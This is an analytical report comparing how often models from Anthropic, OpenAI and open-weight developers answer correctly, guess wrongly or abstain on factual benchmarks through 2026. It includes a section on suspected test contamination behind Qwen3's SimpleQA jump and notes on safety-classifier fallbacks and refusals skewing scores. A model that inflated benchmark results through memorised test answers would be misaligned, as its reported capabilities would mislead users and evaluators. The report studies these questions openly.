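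As with Google's models, rewards in reinforcement learning are a plausible cause of the high abstention rates of Anthropic's models in 2025, but Anthropic describes its training too generally to confirm this.

### From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

The next table shows the AA-Omniscience results for Anthropic's models. Accuracy and the AA hallucination rate are Artificial Analysis's figures, and the last three columns are calculated from them. "Neither" again combines abstentions with partially correct answers. Only models tested on the same version of the benchmark are directly comparable.

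| Model | Version | Correct | AA hallucination rate | Wrong | Neither | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 47.0% | 62.8% | 33.3% | 19.7% | +14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 48.8% | 39.3% | 20.1% | 31.1% | +29 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65.0% | 63.6% | 22.3% | 12.7% | +43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.1 | 65.5% | 50.3% | 17.4% | 17.1% | +48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68.4% | 70.0% | 22.1% | 9.5% | +46 |

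Opus 4.6 already left fewer questions unanswered than Opus 4.1, which had led the test at its launch with 36% right and 31% wrong. Artificial Analysis changed the grader between the two results, but that is unlikely to explain Opus 4.6's 11-point gain in accuracy. Opus 4.6 evidently recalled more facts, and it gave slightly more wrong answers because it attempted more questions.

Opus 4.8 reversed that, giving 13 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than Opus 4.6 and about two more right ones. If Opus 4.6 had instead withheld about 11 more answers at random, it would have lost nearly seven right answers and fewer than five wrong ones. Google had made almost the same change with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

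Anthropic's own test results are consistent with this. In the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Anthropic says Opus 4.8's net score had risen mainly because it abstained when uncertain. Of the Claude models compared, Opus 4.8 had the lowest error rate on three of the four closed-book tests (100Q-Hard, SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience and ECLeKTic, a Google test in twelve languages). Its caution therefore wasn't limited to AA-Omniscience, whose prompt warns every model against guessing.

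Opus 4.8 also did best on questions that assume something false. In this test, Anthropic asks a model whether an invented concept exists, and separately asks a question that assumes it does, such as how people usually apply it. The model passes only if it rejects the concept both times. One invented concept from an earlier version of the test was "the Martinez-Singh hypothesis of atoll succession". Mythos 5 came second among the Claude models.

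Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, with the same parameters and extra safeguards. It improved in a different way, giving 16 more right answers and two more wrong ones per hundred AA-Omniscience questions than Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Mythos 5 also improved by answering more questions correctly rather than by declining more.

Much of that knowledge was already present in Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026 as its most capable model yet. According to hugobowne's summary of its system card, Mythos Preview got 60.1% of 100Q-Hard right, compared with 41% for Opus 4.6. It was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. The 19-point gap between the two models is probably real even though the question set is small, and the much larger AA-Omniscience shows a similar gap between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.

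### Why Fable 5's hallucination rate rose

*Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience for both accuracy and the overall index, but 15th for its non-hallucination rate. Fable 5's hallucination rate was 63.6%, against 39.3% for Opus 4.8. This makes Fable 5 look much less truthful, but it gave only about two more wrong answers per hundred questions than Opus 4.8.

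The difference lies mainly in the denominator. Opus 4.8 failed to answer 51.2% of the questions correctly, and Fable 5 only 35.0%. The AA rates are therefore

Opus 4.8: 20.1 / 51.2 = 39.3%

Fable 5: 22.3 / 35.0 = 63.6%

If Fable 5 had given the same number of wrong answers as Opus 4.8, its rate would still have been 57.5%. About three-quarters of the increase therefore comes from Fable 5 missing fewer questions, and the rest from its additional wrong answers.

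Despite this arithmetic, Fable 5 may have been more willing to guess than Opus 4.8. If it had learned the answers to a random selection of the questions Opus 4.8 hadn't answered correctly, and treated the rest as Opus 4.8 did, its wrong answers would have fallen to about 14 per hundred questions and its AA rate would have stayed at 39.3%. Instead it gave 22 wrong answers per hundred. Either most of its new knowledge covered questions that Opus 4.8 had declined, or it had become more willing to guess when it didn't know. Both may be true, and the totals aren't enough to distinguish between them.

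Excluding partially correct answers, about 25% of the answers Fable 5 gave were wrong, compared with 29% for Opus 4.8. However, Fable 5 was less likely to warn the user when it didn't have the answer.

Greater knowledge might have made the model less cautious. On Lindsey and colleagues' account, a model that recognizes more names would switch off its default refusal more often, including when it has learned about the person but not the fact asked for. Nobody appears to have tested this on Fable 5. Anthropic could also have changed the balance of rewards in post-training, perhaps because users complained about models that declined to answer too often.

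### When another model answers

Some of the answers recorded for Fable 5 came from a different model. Anthropic runs classifiers alongside Fable 5, programs that detect sensitive requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or frontier AI development, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggers a classifier goes to the latest Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 came out, and the app tells the user which model replied. Developers using the API have to enable this fallback themselves.

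*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, says that Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's overall index, mostly science questions. Artificial Analysis kept those answers, so the scores combine the two models' results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a version of the article on DeepLearning.AI's main site, says that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis lists its version 1.1 results for both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 as "Default Fallback".

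The blending probably matters little for the comparison between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. If 8% of the AA-Omniscience questions also went to Opus 4.8, and it did as well on them as on the rest, Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered itself would be 66.4% rather than 65.0%. Its error rate would be almost unchanged at 22.4%, and its AA hallucination rate would rise to about 67%. The blending makes the two models look slightly more alike than they are, and it can't have created Fable 5's lead in accuracy.

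Disabling the fallback could distort the results more. If each blocked question counted as an abstention, then, on the same assumptions, accuracy would fall to 61% and the AA hallucination rate to 53%. Fable 5 would seem better at abstaining when it doesn't know the answer, but only because a safety filter had blocked questions about, say, toxins. These refusals don't depend on whether the model knows the answer, so a test of abstention should count them separately.

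Anthropic avoids the problem in its own factual tests by running Mythos, which has the same parameters as Fable but doesn't hand questions to another model. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives Mythos 5.1 a net score of 0.57, or 57 on the usual scale, on the public questions of AA-Omniscience. Fable 5.1 scored 43 on Artificial Analysis's full version 1 of the benchmark. Fallback probably explains little of that 14-point gap, since falling back on 8% of questions would lower Fable 5's score by only about one point.

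Chance could explain some of the gap, because with 600 questions the margin of error is about six points either way. The two companies may also have used different prompts and effort settings, and Anthropic's grading has no category for partially correct answers. The model may also have seen some of the questions in training. Jackson and colleagues published them in November 2025, and the training data for Mythos 5.1 runs to June 2026. Anthropic removes duplicates and filters its data, but this may not remove every copy of a public test. Running Mythos 5.1 on the private questions would show whether seeing the public ones affected its score.

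### Whether Claude still abstains more

The old description of Anthropic's models as cautious fits Opus 4.8 but not the Fable models. On version 1 of AA-Omniscience, Fable 5 left at most 13% of the questions unanswered, compared with up to 31% for Opus 4.8, 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 18% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5 was still more cautious than Gemini 3 Pro, which left at most 4% unanswered.

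Fable 5.1 went further in the same direction, in line with Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5. On version 1.1 of the full test, Fable 5.1 gave a wrong answer to 70% of the questions it didn't get right. That is well above Opus 4.1's 48% on the original version, although the versions are not strictly comparable.

Opus 5.5 is more cautious than Fable 5.1 and, for many purposes, the better choice for answering from memory alone. It gave about three fewer right answers per hundred questions and five fewer wrong ones. Fable 5.1 is better only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 0.6 times the benefit of a right one. But even Opus 5.5 gave 17 wrong answers per hundred, compared with five for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. Carbon also gave seven fewer right answers than Opus 5.5, but that is worth accepting for anyone who can't check what the model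 tells them.

Anthropic's summaries can give a different impression because they use "hallucination" for several faults. The Fable 5.1 card says that Mythos 5.1 "hallucinates less" than earlier models in an automated audit, but the relevant measure there is whether the model misreports files, tool results or a user's messages. The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 gave more wrong answers from memory than Mythos 5. Anthropic also says hallucination is "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that statement summarizes its alignment tests, not a closed-book error rate.

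Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists coding, reasoning and vision among the improvements, and says that the new models communicate more clearly and cost less. These improvements don't imply that Fable 5.2 can recall more facts or declines to answer more readily. Earlier models are also a poor guide, since some Anthropic releases were more cautious than their predecessors and others were less cautious.

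## OpenAI's models: from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI's models answered more questions correctly with each main release after GPT-5.1, but until the summer of 2026 they also declined to answer fewer. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol was attempting nearly every question on AA-Omniscience and getting 37% wrong. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, halved that rate, mainly by declining more often. OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained how it made this change.

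### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.1 came second when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience. It answered about as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but guessed much less, with an AA hallucination rate of about 51%, compared with 81% for GPT-5.

The table follows OpenAI's main models on version 1 of the test. The words in brackets are reasoning-effort settings, where known. The highest is "max", followed by "xhigh" and "high". The accuracy figures and all the hallucination rates except GPT-5.5's come from Artificial Analysis. The other figures are calculated from the published scores. "Neither" again combines abstentions with partially correct answers.

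| Model on AA-Omniscience v1 | Correct | AA hallucination rate | Wrong | Neither | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 37.7% | 51.9% | 32.3% | 30.0% | +5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.3% | 81.2% | 45.2% | 10.5% | −1 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | about 86% | 37% | 6% | +20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 59.4% | 92.2% | 37.4% | 3.2% | +22 |

The GPT-5.5 row uses the accuracy and net score that Jackson and colleagues listed in April 2026. Another set of figures for the model, 58.0% accuracy and an 89.0% hallucination rate, also gives about 37 wrong answers per hundred questions.

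GPT-5.2, released only a month after GPT-5.1, left about 20 fewer questions per hundred unanswered or partly answered. It gave seven more right answers per hundred and 13 more wrong ones. Its hallucination rate returned to GPT-5's level, and its net score fell just below zero. In OpenAI's own test, however, GPT-5.2 made fewer false claims than GPT-5.1, according to the AI news site Aigazine. That test used prompts modelled on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which rarely consist of a series of obscure questions.

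The next models were more accurate but just as likely to guess instead of declining to answer. Aigazine reported an accuracy of roughly 50% and a hallucination rate of close to 89% for GPT-5.4, which works out to about 44 wrong answers per hundred questions. GPT-5.5 gave 37. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) presents GPT-5.6 Sol as the flagship of a family of three. Sol gave about two more right answers per hundred than GPT-5.5 and no fewer wrong ones.

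Accuracy therefore rose with every model in the table, while the error rate rose, fell and then held steady. GPT-5.1 gave the fewest right answers of the four models, but also the fewest wrong ones. GPT-5.5 gave 19 more right answers per hundred questions and five more wrong ones, which makes it the better choice of the two unless a wrong answer does about four times as much harm as a right one does good. If wrong answers are that harmful, neither model's memory is safe to rely on.

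In September 2025, OpenAI researchers argued that models guess because developers judge them by accuracy. The company's next releases after GPT-5.1 largely match what that argument predicts. Accuracy rose, while the share of questions left unanswered or partly answered fell from 30% to 3%. This is only circumstantial evidence that accuracy scores caused the guessing.

### Fewer errors and a higher hallucination rate

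GPT-5.5 was better for users than GPT-5.2, giving 13 more right answers and eight fewer wrong ones per hundred questions, but its AA hallucination rate was higher.

GPT-5.2 failed to answer about 56 of every 100 questions correctly, including 45 that it answered wrongly. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 43 and 37. Wrong answers fell by 18% but total failures fell by 23%, so the AA rate, the share of failures that were wrong answers, rose from 81% to 86%.

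The higher rate does reflect a real weakness. If GPT-5.5 had guessed on the same share of its misses as GPT-5.2 did, it would have given 35 wrong answers per hundred questions instead of 37. Some rivals were already giving far fewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy as GPT-5.5 but gave about 15 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate on version 1 fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose four points to about 63%. Wrong answers fell from 37 per hundred questions to about 19.

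The comparison is fair because Artificial Analysis used the same questions and grader for both models. The grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, is also from OpenAI, but any leniency towards OpenAI's models would presumably have helped Sol as much as Astra.

The gain in accuracy can account for only about four of the 18 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions. The rest became abstentions and partial answers, which rose from 3% to about 18%. If Sol had withheld 15 more answers per hundred questions at random, it would have lost about nine right answers and avoided only six wrong ones. Astra must have been much better than chance at picking which answers to withhold, unless it had also learned enough new facts to make up for losing many right answers. Google had achieved a similar result with Gemini 3.1 Pro seven months earlier, and Anthropic with Claude Opus 4.8.

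OpenAI's cheaper Terra models changed even more. The next table uses Artificial Analysis's accuracy and hallucination rates for version 1.1 of the test, so its figures aren't comparable with those in the first table.

| Model on AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Correct | AA hallucination rate | Wrong | Neither | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42.3% | 89.4% | 51.6% | 6.1% | −9 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 47.6% | 34.5% | 18.1% | 34.3% | +30 |
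| GPT-6 Astra | 61.6% | 49.8% | 19.1% | 19.3% | +42 |

GPT-5.6 Terra gave more wrong answers than right ones. Its successor gave about a third as many wrong answers and slightly more right ones, but left far more questions unanswered.

GPT-6.1 Terra also has a much lower hallucination rate than Astra, mainly because it abstained or gave partial answers more often. Astra is still the better source of facts from memory, since it gave 14 more right answers per hundred questions and only one more wrong answer.

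### What OpenAI has said about the change

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to years of research and "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", but doesn't connect any of these with how often the model declines a question. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions changes ranging from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning, but uses them to explain why Astra is better at staying within its instructions and permissions.

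OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* comes closest to an explanation. OpenAI trained these two cheaper models with methods similar to Astra's, and says this gave them Astra's advances in factuality. The Terra results fit that account, because Terra is also cheaper and has much less knowledge than Astra, but it became cautious too. The cause is therefore more likely to be a shared training method than Astra's greater knowledge.

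The method might have been general training in honesty. In one of the system card's tests, a task needs a web search but the search tool is unavailable. At maximum effort, Astra failed to mention this one-tenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Training a model to report a missing tool may also teach it to report that it can't recall a date. But OpenAI had already trained GPT-5 to report such problems, and GPT-5 still guessed at most of the AA-Omniscience questions it couldn't answer.

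OpenAI might instead have changed the rewards for factual questions, or trained the GPT-6 models to follow requests for caution like the one in AA-Omniscience's prompt. The same two explanations are possible for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

SimpleQA, run without a warning against guessing, could help settle this. GPT-5's system card included it, but the hallucination section of Astra's card uses a different test, built from ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. OpenAI measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the one the user reported. It says Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the reported ones. OpenAI uses the same kind of test in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on those models, and in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1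 Terra.

Such conversations are closer to everyday use than trivia questions about awards. OpenAI chose cases in which models had gone wrong, so it rightly warns that the error rates don't apply to ordinary conversations. The choice also favours new models over old ones, as it probably did in OpenAI's 2023 tests of GPT-4. Neither measure separates a correct reply from one that leaves out the doubtful fact, so the test can't show whether Astra gave more correct facts or left out more doubtful ones.

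OpenAI also published a headline hallucination rate for Astra from an internal test. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the figure changed twice within about a day of the launch. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gave hardly any detail about the test, not even the number of questions.

### High effort compared with maximum effort

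The main results for OpenAI's models were measured at different effort settings, which could account for some of the changes between them. But the setting seems to matter little near the top of the scale. GPT-5.5's accuracy in April was 56% at high effort and 57% at xhigh.

In September, Jackson and colleagues listed Astra's net scores on version 1 as 44 at high effort and 43 at xhigh. The score of 44 was the highest of any model at the time. Maximum effort was not among the top three results, so it can't have scored higher than xhigh. A one-point gap between rounded scores is too small to show that the extra reasoning did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. How often the model guesses can still change even when net scores are similar.

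More reasoning also costs more, and someone who only wants facts from memory has no reason to pay for the top setting. On Artificial Analysis's overall index, which mostly measures work other than recalling facts, Astra's average cost per task rose from $0.82 at low effort to $3.26 at maximum.

Differences between the models are probably larger at low reasoning effort. OpenAI says that in its test on reported errors, Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol was especially large at very low reasoning settings. This may be because Sol made more mistakes when it had little time to reason, which left more room for improvement. On SimpleQA, however, Zhao and colleagues had found that GPT-5 gave more wrong answers at high effort than at low. Artificial Analysis compared Sol and Astra only at maximum effort, so its results may understate or overstate the change for people who use faster settings.

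### GPT-6.2: a partial return to guessing

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the hallucination rates on version 1.1 at maximum effort are 59% for Astra and 55% for Sol. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50%, so the rate for OpenAI's top model rose again.

GPT-6.2 Astra probably gave about as many wrong answers as GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis ranks it second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so its accuracy was above the 65.5% of Claude Opus 5.5. With a hallucination rate of 59%, it gave at most about 20 wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with 19 for GPT-6 Astra. If its accuracy was above 67.6%, it gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-6 Astra.

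However, it was more willing to answer. By the same arithmetic, it left at most 14% of the questions unanswered or partly answered, down from 19% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5 had also been more willing to answer than Opus 4.8, by a much larger margin.

GPT-6.2 Sol has a lower rate than GPT-6.2 Astra but may not give fewer wrong answers. With a rate of 55%, it would need an accuracy of about 64%, higher than GPT-6 Astra's, to give fewer than 20 wrong answers per hundred questions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has sections on professional work, computer use, coding style and cybersecurity but none on factuality. The September post on GPT-6 Sol and Luna had a separate section on it.

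## Open-weight models, 2024 to 2026

Open-weight models fell further behind closed models in accuracy during 2025, then closed part of the gap in 2026. On AA-Omniscience, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed model by 4 percentage points in January 2025, 25 in November 2025 and about 20 in late 2026. In how often they guess, open-weight models differ far more from one another than from closed models. On version 1.1 of the test, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a wrong answer to 94% of the questions it didn't get right, while Cohere's Command A+ did so for 14%.

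Three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Moonshot AI (Kimi), make most of the leading open-weight models. Meta's Llama models were their main rivals in 2024. These companies don't publish the weights of every model. Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen3 Max, and when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it had only announced plans to publish the weights.

### Accuracy from Llama 3.1 to Kimi K2.5

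The SimpleQA scores in the table come from the developers. DeepSeek's V3 technical report includes scores for the Llama and Qwen2.5 models, and Alibaba's model card for the July 2025 Qwen3 update gives both Qwen3 scores. The AA-Omniscience figures come from the list Jackson and colleagues published in March 2026, except the rate for Llama 3.1 405B, which dates from the test's launch.

| Model | Released | Parameters | SimpleQA accuracy | AA-Omniscience v1 accuracy | AA hallucination rate |
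|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 17.1% | – | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 72 billion | 9.1% | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 24.9% | 25.4% | 89.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 30.1% | 30.7% | 89.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400 billion | – | 24.3% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3 235B, no reasoning | April 2025 | 235 billion | 12.2% | 18.2% | 87.0% |
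| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 31.0% | 26.8% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3 235B update, no reasoning | July 2025 | 235 billion | 54.3% | 16.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3 Max (no weights) | September 2025 | – | – | 24.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3 Max Thinking (no weights) | January 2026 | – | – | 29.9% | 91.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1 trillion | – | 34.3% | 64.6% |

Accuracy broadly rises with the number of parameters, except for Qwen3's July 2025 SimpleQA score. Withholding the weights was not associated with better recall. Qwen3 Max, whose weights were withheld, was slightly less accurate than Kimi K2, which anyone could download.

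DeepSeek's models compared better with OpenAI's models of the time on AA-Omniscience than on SimpleQA. On SimpleQA, V3 was 13 points behind GPT-4o, and R1 was 17 points behind o1. On AA-Omniscience, R1 was only four points behind o1, and V3 was ahead of the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, by 25.4% to 19.7%. The main reason is probably the prompt. GPT-4o answers nearly everything on SimpleQA, but on AA-Omniscience, where models are prompted to be cautious, it declined or only partly answered half of the questions, compared with 8% for V3. SimpleQA is therefore the better measure of these models' knowledge, and the gap in early 2025 was wider than the AA-Omniscience scores suggest.

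### The lag behind closed models

The next table pairs the most accurate open-weight model found for this report with the most accurate closed model from about the same date. Both models in each pair were tested on the same version of AA-Omniscience.

| Date | Open-weight model | Accuracy | Closed model | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 30.7% | o1 | 34.7% | 4 |
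| November 2025 | DeepSeek R1 (May update) | 31.0% | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.9% | 25 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 34.3% | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.9% | 22 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 43% | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 14 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 46% | Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 19 |
| October 2026 (v1.1) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 48.9% | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.4% | 20 |

The July row lists Kimi K3 as an open model, although its weights had not yet been released. The V4 Pro figure is calculated from the model's net score and hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026).

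The highest accuracy among open-weight models rose by less than four points between January 2025 and January 2026, while the highest among closed models rose by 21. Open-weight models then gained about 12 points over the next six months, as DeepSeek and Moonshot released much larger models.

The April comparison is the most informative. When V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 didn't answer correctly, both usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining, so the 14-point gap between them can't be due to V4 Pro declining questions. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro declined more questions than the Claude models beside them in the table, so part of those gaps may be due to declined questions rather than missing knowledge.

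Measured in time, the lag is roughly a year, though the margin of error is wide. No open-weight model on the March 2026 list had matched the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. V4 Pro passed o1 in April 2026, when o1 was 16 months old. It was also slightly more accurate than Grok 4 (41%), which was then nine months old. Kimi K3 was still ten points below Gemini 3 Pro, which is eight months older.

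### From 14% to 94%: how often open models guess

Open-weight models do not show the same lag in hallucination rates. In March 2026, GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z AI, had a rate of 34%, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and roughly 80% for GPT-5.2. The table covers several developers through 2026. The wrong answers, the "neither" column and some of the net scores are calculated from the published scores.

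| Model | Version | Correct | AA hallucination rate | Wrong | Neither | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 1 | 29.3% | 90.3% | 63.9% | 6.9% | −35 |
| GLM-5 | 1 | 26.9% | 34.0% | 24.9% | 48.3% | +2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 | 34.3% | 64.6% | 42.4% | 23.3% | −8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 33% | 39% | 26% | 41% | +6 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 46% | 51% | 28% | 26% | +18 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33.5% | 81.7% | 54.3% | 12.2% | −21 |
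| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 | about 43% | 94% | 53% | 3% | −10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1 | 37% | 96% | 60% | 3% | −23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (July update) | 1 | 37% | 84% | 53% | 10% | −16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.1 | 45.2% | 94.1% | 51.6% | 3.2% | −6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 48.9% | 37.3% | 19.1% | 32.0% | +30 |
| Command A+ | 1.1 | 9.8% | 13.9% | 12.5% | 77.7% | −3 |

GLM-5 gave 39 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than GLM-4.7 and only two fewer right ones. Moonshot made a similar change with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) put K2.6's hallucination rate at 39%, close to Claude Opus 4.7's 36%. Kimi K3 then answered 13 more questions correctly per hundred than K2.6, and its hallucination rate rose to 51%. Artificial Analysis (2026) described this rise as a regression, but K3 gave only one or two more wrong answers per hundred. The rate is a share of the questions a model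 misses, and it rose mostly because K3 missed fewer.

By contrast, DeepSeek's V4 Pro answered more questions correctly than V3.2 but almost stopped declining to answer, so it gave nearly as many wrong answers. DeepSeek corrected this slightly in its cheaper model, V4 Flash. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the July update gave fewer wrong answers with the same accuracy, entirely because the model declined more often.

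V4 Pro scored higher on version 1.1 than on version 1, even though most models' net scores fell. The two scores may come from different versions of the model, since Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813の知能、性能、料金の分析* lists an August 2026 update with the same number of parameters.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a much better source of facts from memory than V4 Pro. It gave four more right answers and 32 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. Its results almost match those of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra.

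Command A+ is harder to judge. When it came out in May, Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026) ranked it first for avoiding hallucinations and said it "knows its limits". That description is generous, because the model gave more wrong answers than right ones. Artificial Analysis still lists it third on version 1.1, behind two Gemini 4 models. Its accuracy is close to the 8% that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B got on version 1, although Command A+ has 218 billion parameters, according to VentureBeat's *Cohere cracks lossless quantization and native citations*. A model that size probably declined many questions whose answers it had stored.

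Llama 3.1 405B was an early example of the same caution, with a rate of 51%. Meta's later Llama 4 Maverick was less cautious, with a rate of 87%.

Small open-weight models vary just as much. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 60,000 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner". They discarded any that appeared in a body of text of over 2.3 trillion tokens, then asked models about the rest. Llama 3.1 8B supplied information about the invented concepts in 7% of its replies, and Google's Gemma 3 12B in 73%. The six main models did so in an average of 16% of replies when asked whether a concept existed and 33% when asked what it meant.

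However, the models that declined most often on invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones. Some of Llama's good result therefore comes from a general tendency to decline rather than an ability to tell real concepts from invented ones.

### The case of Qwen3's SimpleQA score

In July 2025, Alibaba reported that an update had raised Qwen3 235B's SimpleQA accuracy without reasoning from 12.2% to 54.3%, with no change in the number of parameters. The new score was 23 points higher than that of Kimi K2, a model four times as large released the same month, and about equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on SimpleQA Verified. The gain conflicts with Li's finding that SimpleQA accuracy depends mostly on model size and barely improves over time at a given size.

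The test's questions and answers had been public for nine months, so the obvious suspicion is that they had entered the training data, which is known as contamination. Memorizing 4,326 short answers would take up a negligible part of the model's 235 billion parameters, and would be much easier than learning enough obscure facts to answer half of such questions without having seen them.

Alibaba's model card gives a different explanation. It lists substantial gains in rare knowledge across several languages among the update's improvements, but doesn't describe how Alibaba achieved them.

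AA-Omniscience provides a check on this gain because Artificial Analysis first published its questions four months after the update. The model's accuracy on them fell from 18.2% to 16.8%, though it should have risen somewhat if the model had learned many more rare facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 39.0%.

Greater caution explains why the updated model's accuracy fell, but not why it failed to improve. The updated model declined or partly answered about 14 more questions per hundred than the original. If it had fully answered those questions, and been right as often as the original was on the questions it attempted, its accuracy would have been just under 20%. The separate reasoning version of the update did improve, from 18.4% to 23.1%, but it also attempted more questions. Its gain was modest compared with the more than fourfold rise on SimpleQA.

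The other open-weight models scored similarly on SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience. DeepSeek V3's and R1's scores each differed by no more than a point between the two benchmarks, and Kimi K2 scored about four points lower on AA-Omniscience.

Alibaba could have produced this result without training on the test itself, by training the model on large numbers of practice questions generated from Wikipedia, which was a source for about four-fifths of SimpleQA's questions. The model would then have learned real facts of the kind SimpleQA asks about, but not the specialist facts in AA-Omniscience. SimpleQA Verified can't distinguish between these explanations, because its questions come from the original set. The private half of FACTS Parametric would be a better test, since its answers are also on Wikipedia but its questions have never been public.

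Direct contamination seems more likely, given the size of the jump, but the results don't show whether it was deliberate. Either way, the 54.3% is weak evidence of how well the model recalls facts in general.

### What outsiders can do with the weights

If a developer publishes the pretrained version of an open-weight model, from before post-training, anyone can run it. Wizwand's *Factuality on SimpleQA*, a collection of published scores, lists the pretrained version of Kimi K2 at 35.3%, four points above the finished model. Post-training didn't necessarily erase facts, because testers usually show a pretrained model some sample questions with answers, which leads it to attempt every question, while the finished model may decline some.

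Other companies can also retrain the same model, and comparing the versions shows what post-training changes. NVIDIA trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further, while Nous Research applied its own post-training to the pretrained model to make Hermes 4 70B. On the March 2026 list, Meta's version has an accuracy of 19.4% and a hallucination rate of 75%, compared with 16.5% and 69% for NVIDIA's version and 18.2% and 80% for Hermes. With reasoning switched on, Hermes has an accuracy of 23.3% and a hallucination rate of 95%.

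Versions of the larger Llama model differ even more. Meta's version of Llama 3.1 405B had a rate of 51%, while Hermes 4 405B, built on the same pretrained model, has a rate of 80% without reasoning and 95% with it. Artificial Analysis changed the grader between these results, but that could hardly account for a difference of 29 points or more. The comparison suggests that post-training largely determines how often a model guesses, and it is better evidence for this than any closed model provides. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, outsiders can only infer the effect of post-training from the scores.

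DeepSeek's releases show that post-training can also change recall. R1, which the company built from the pretrained version of V3, is five points more accurate than V3 on AA-Omniscience and has the same hallucination rate. A March 2025 update of V3 has both a lower accuracy (22.2%) and a lower hallucination rate (77%) than the original.

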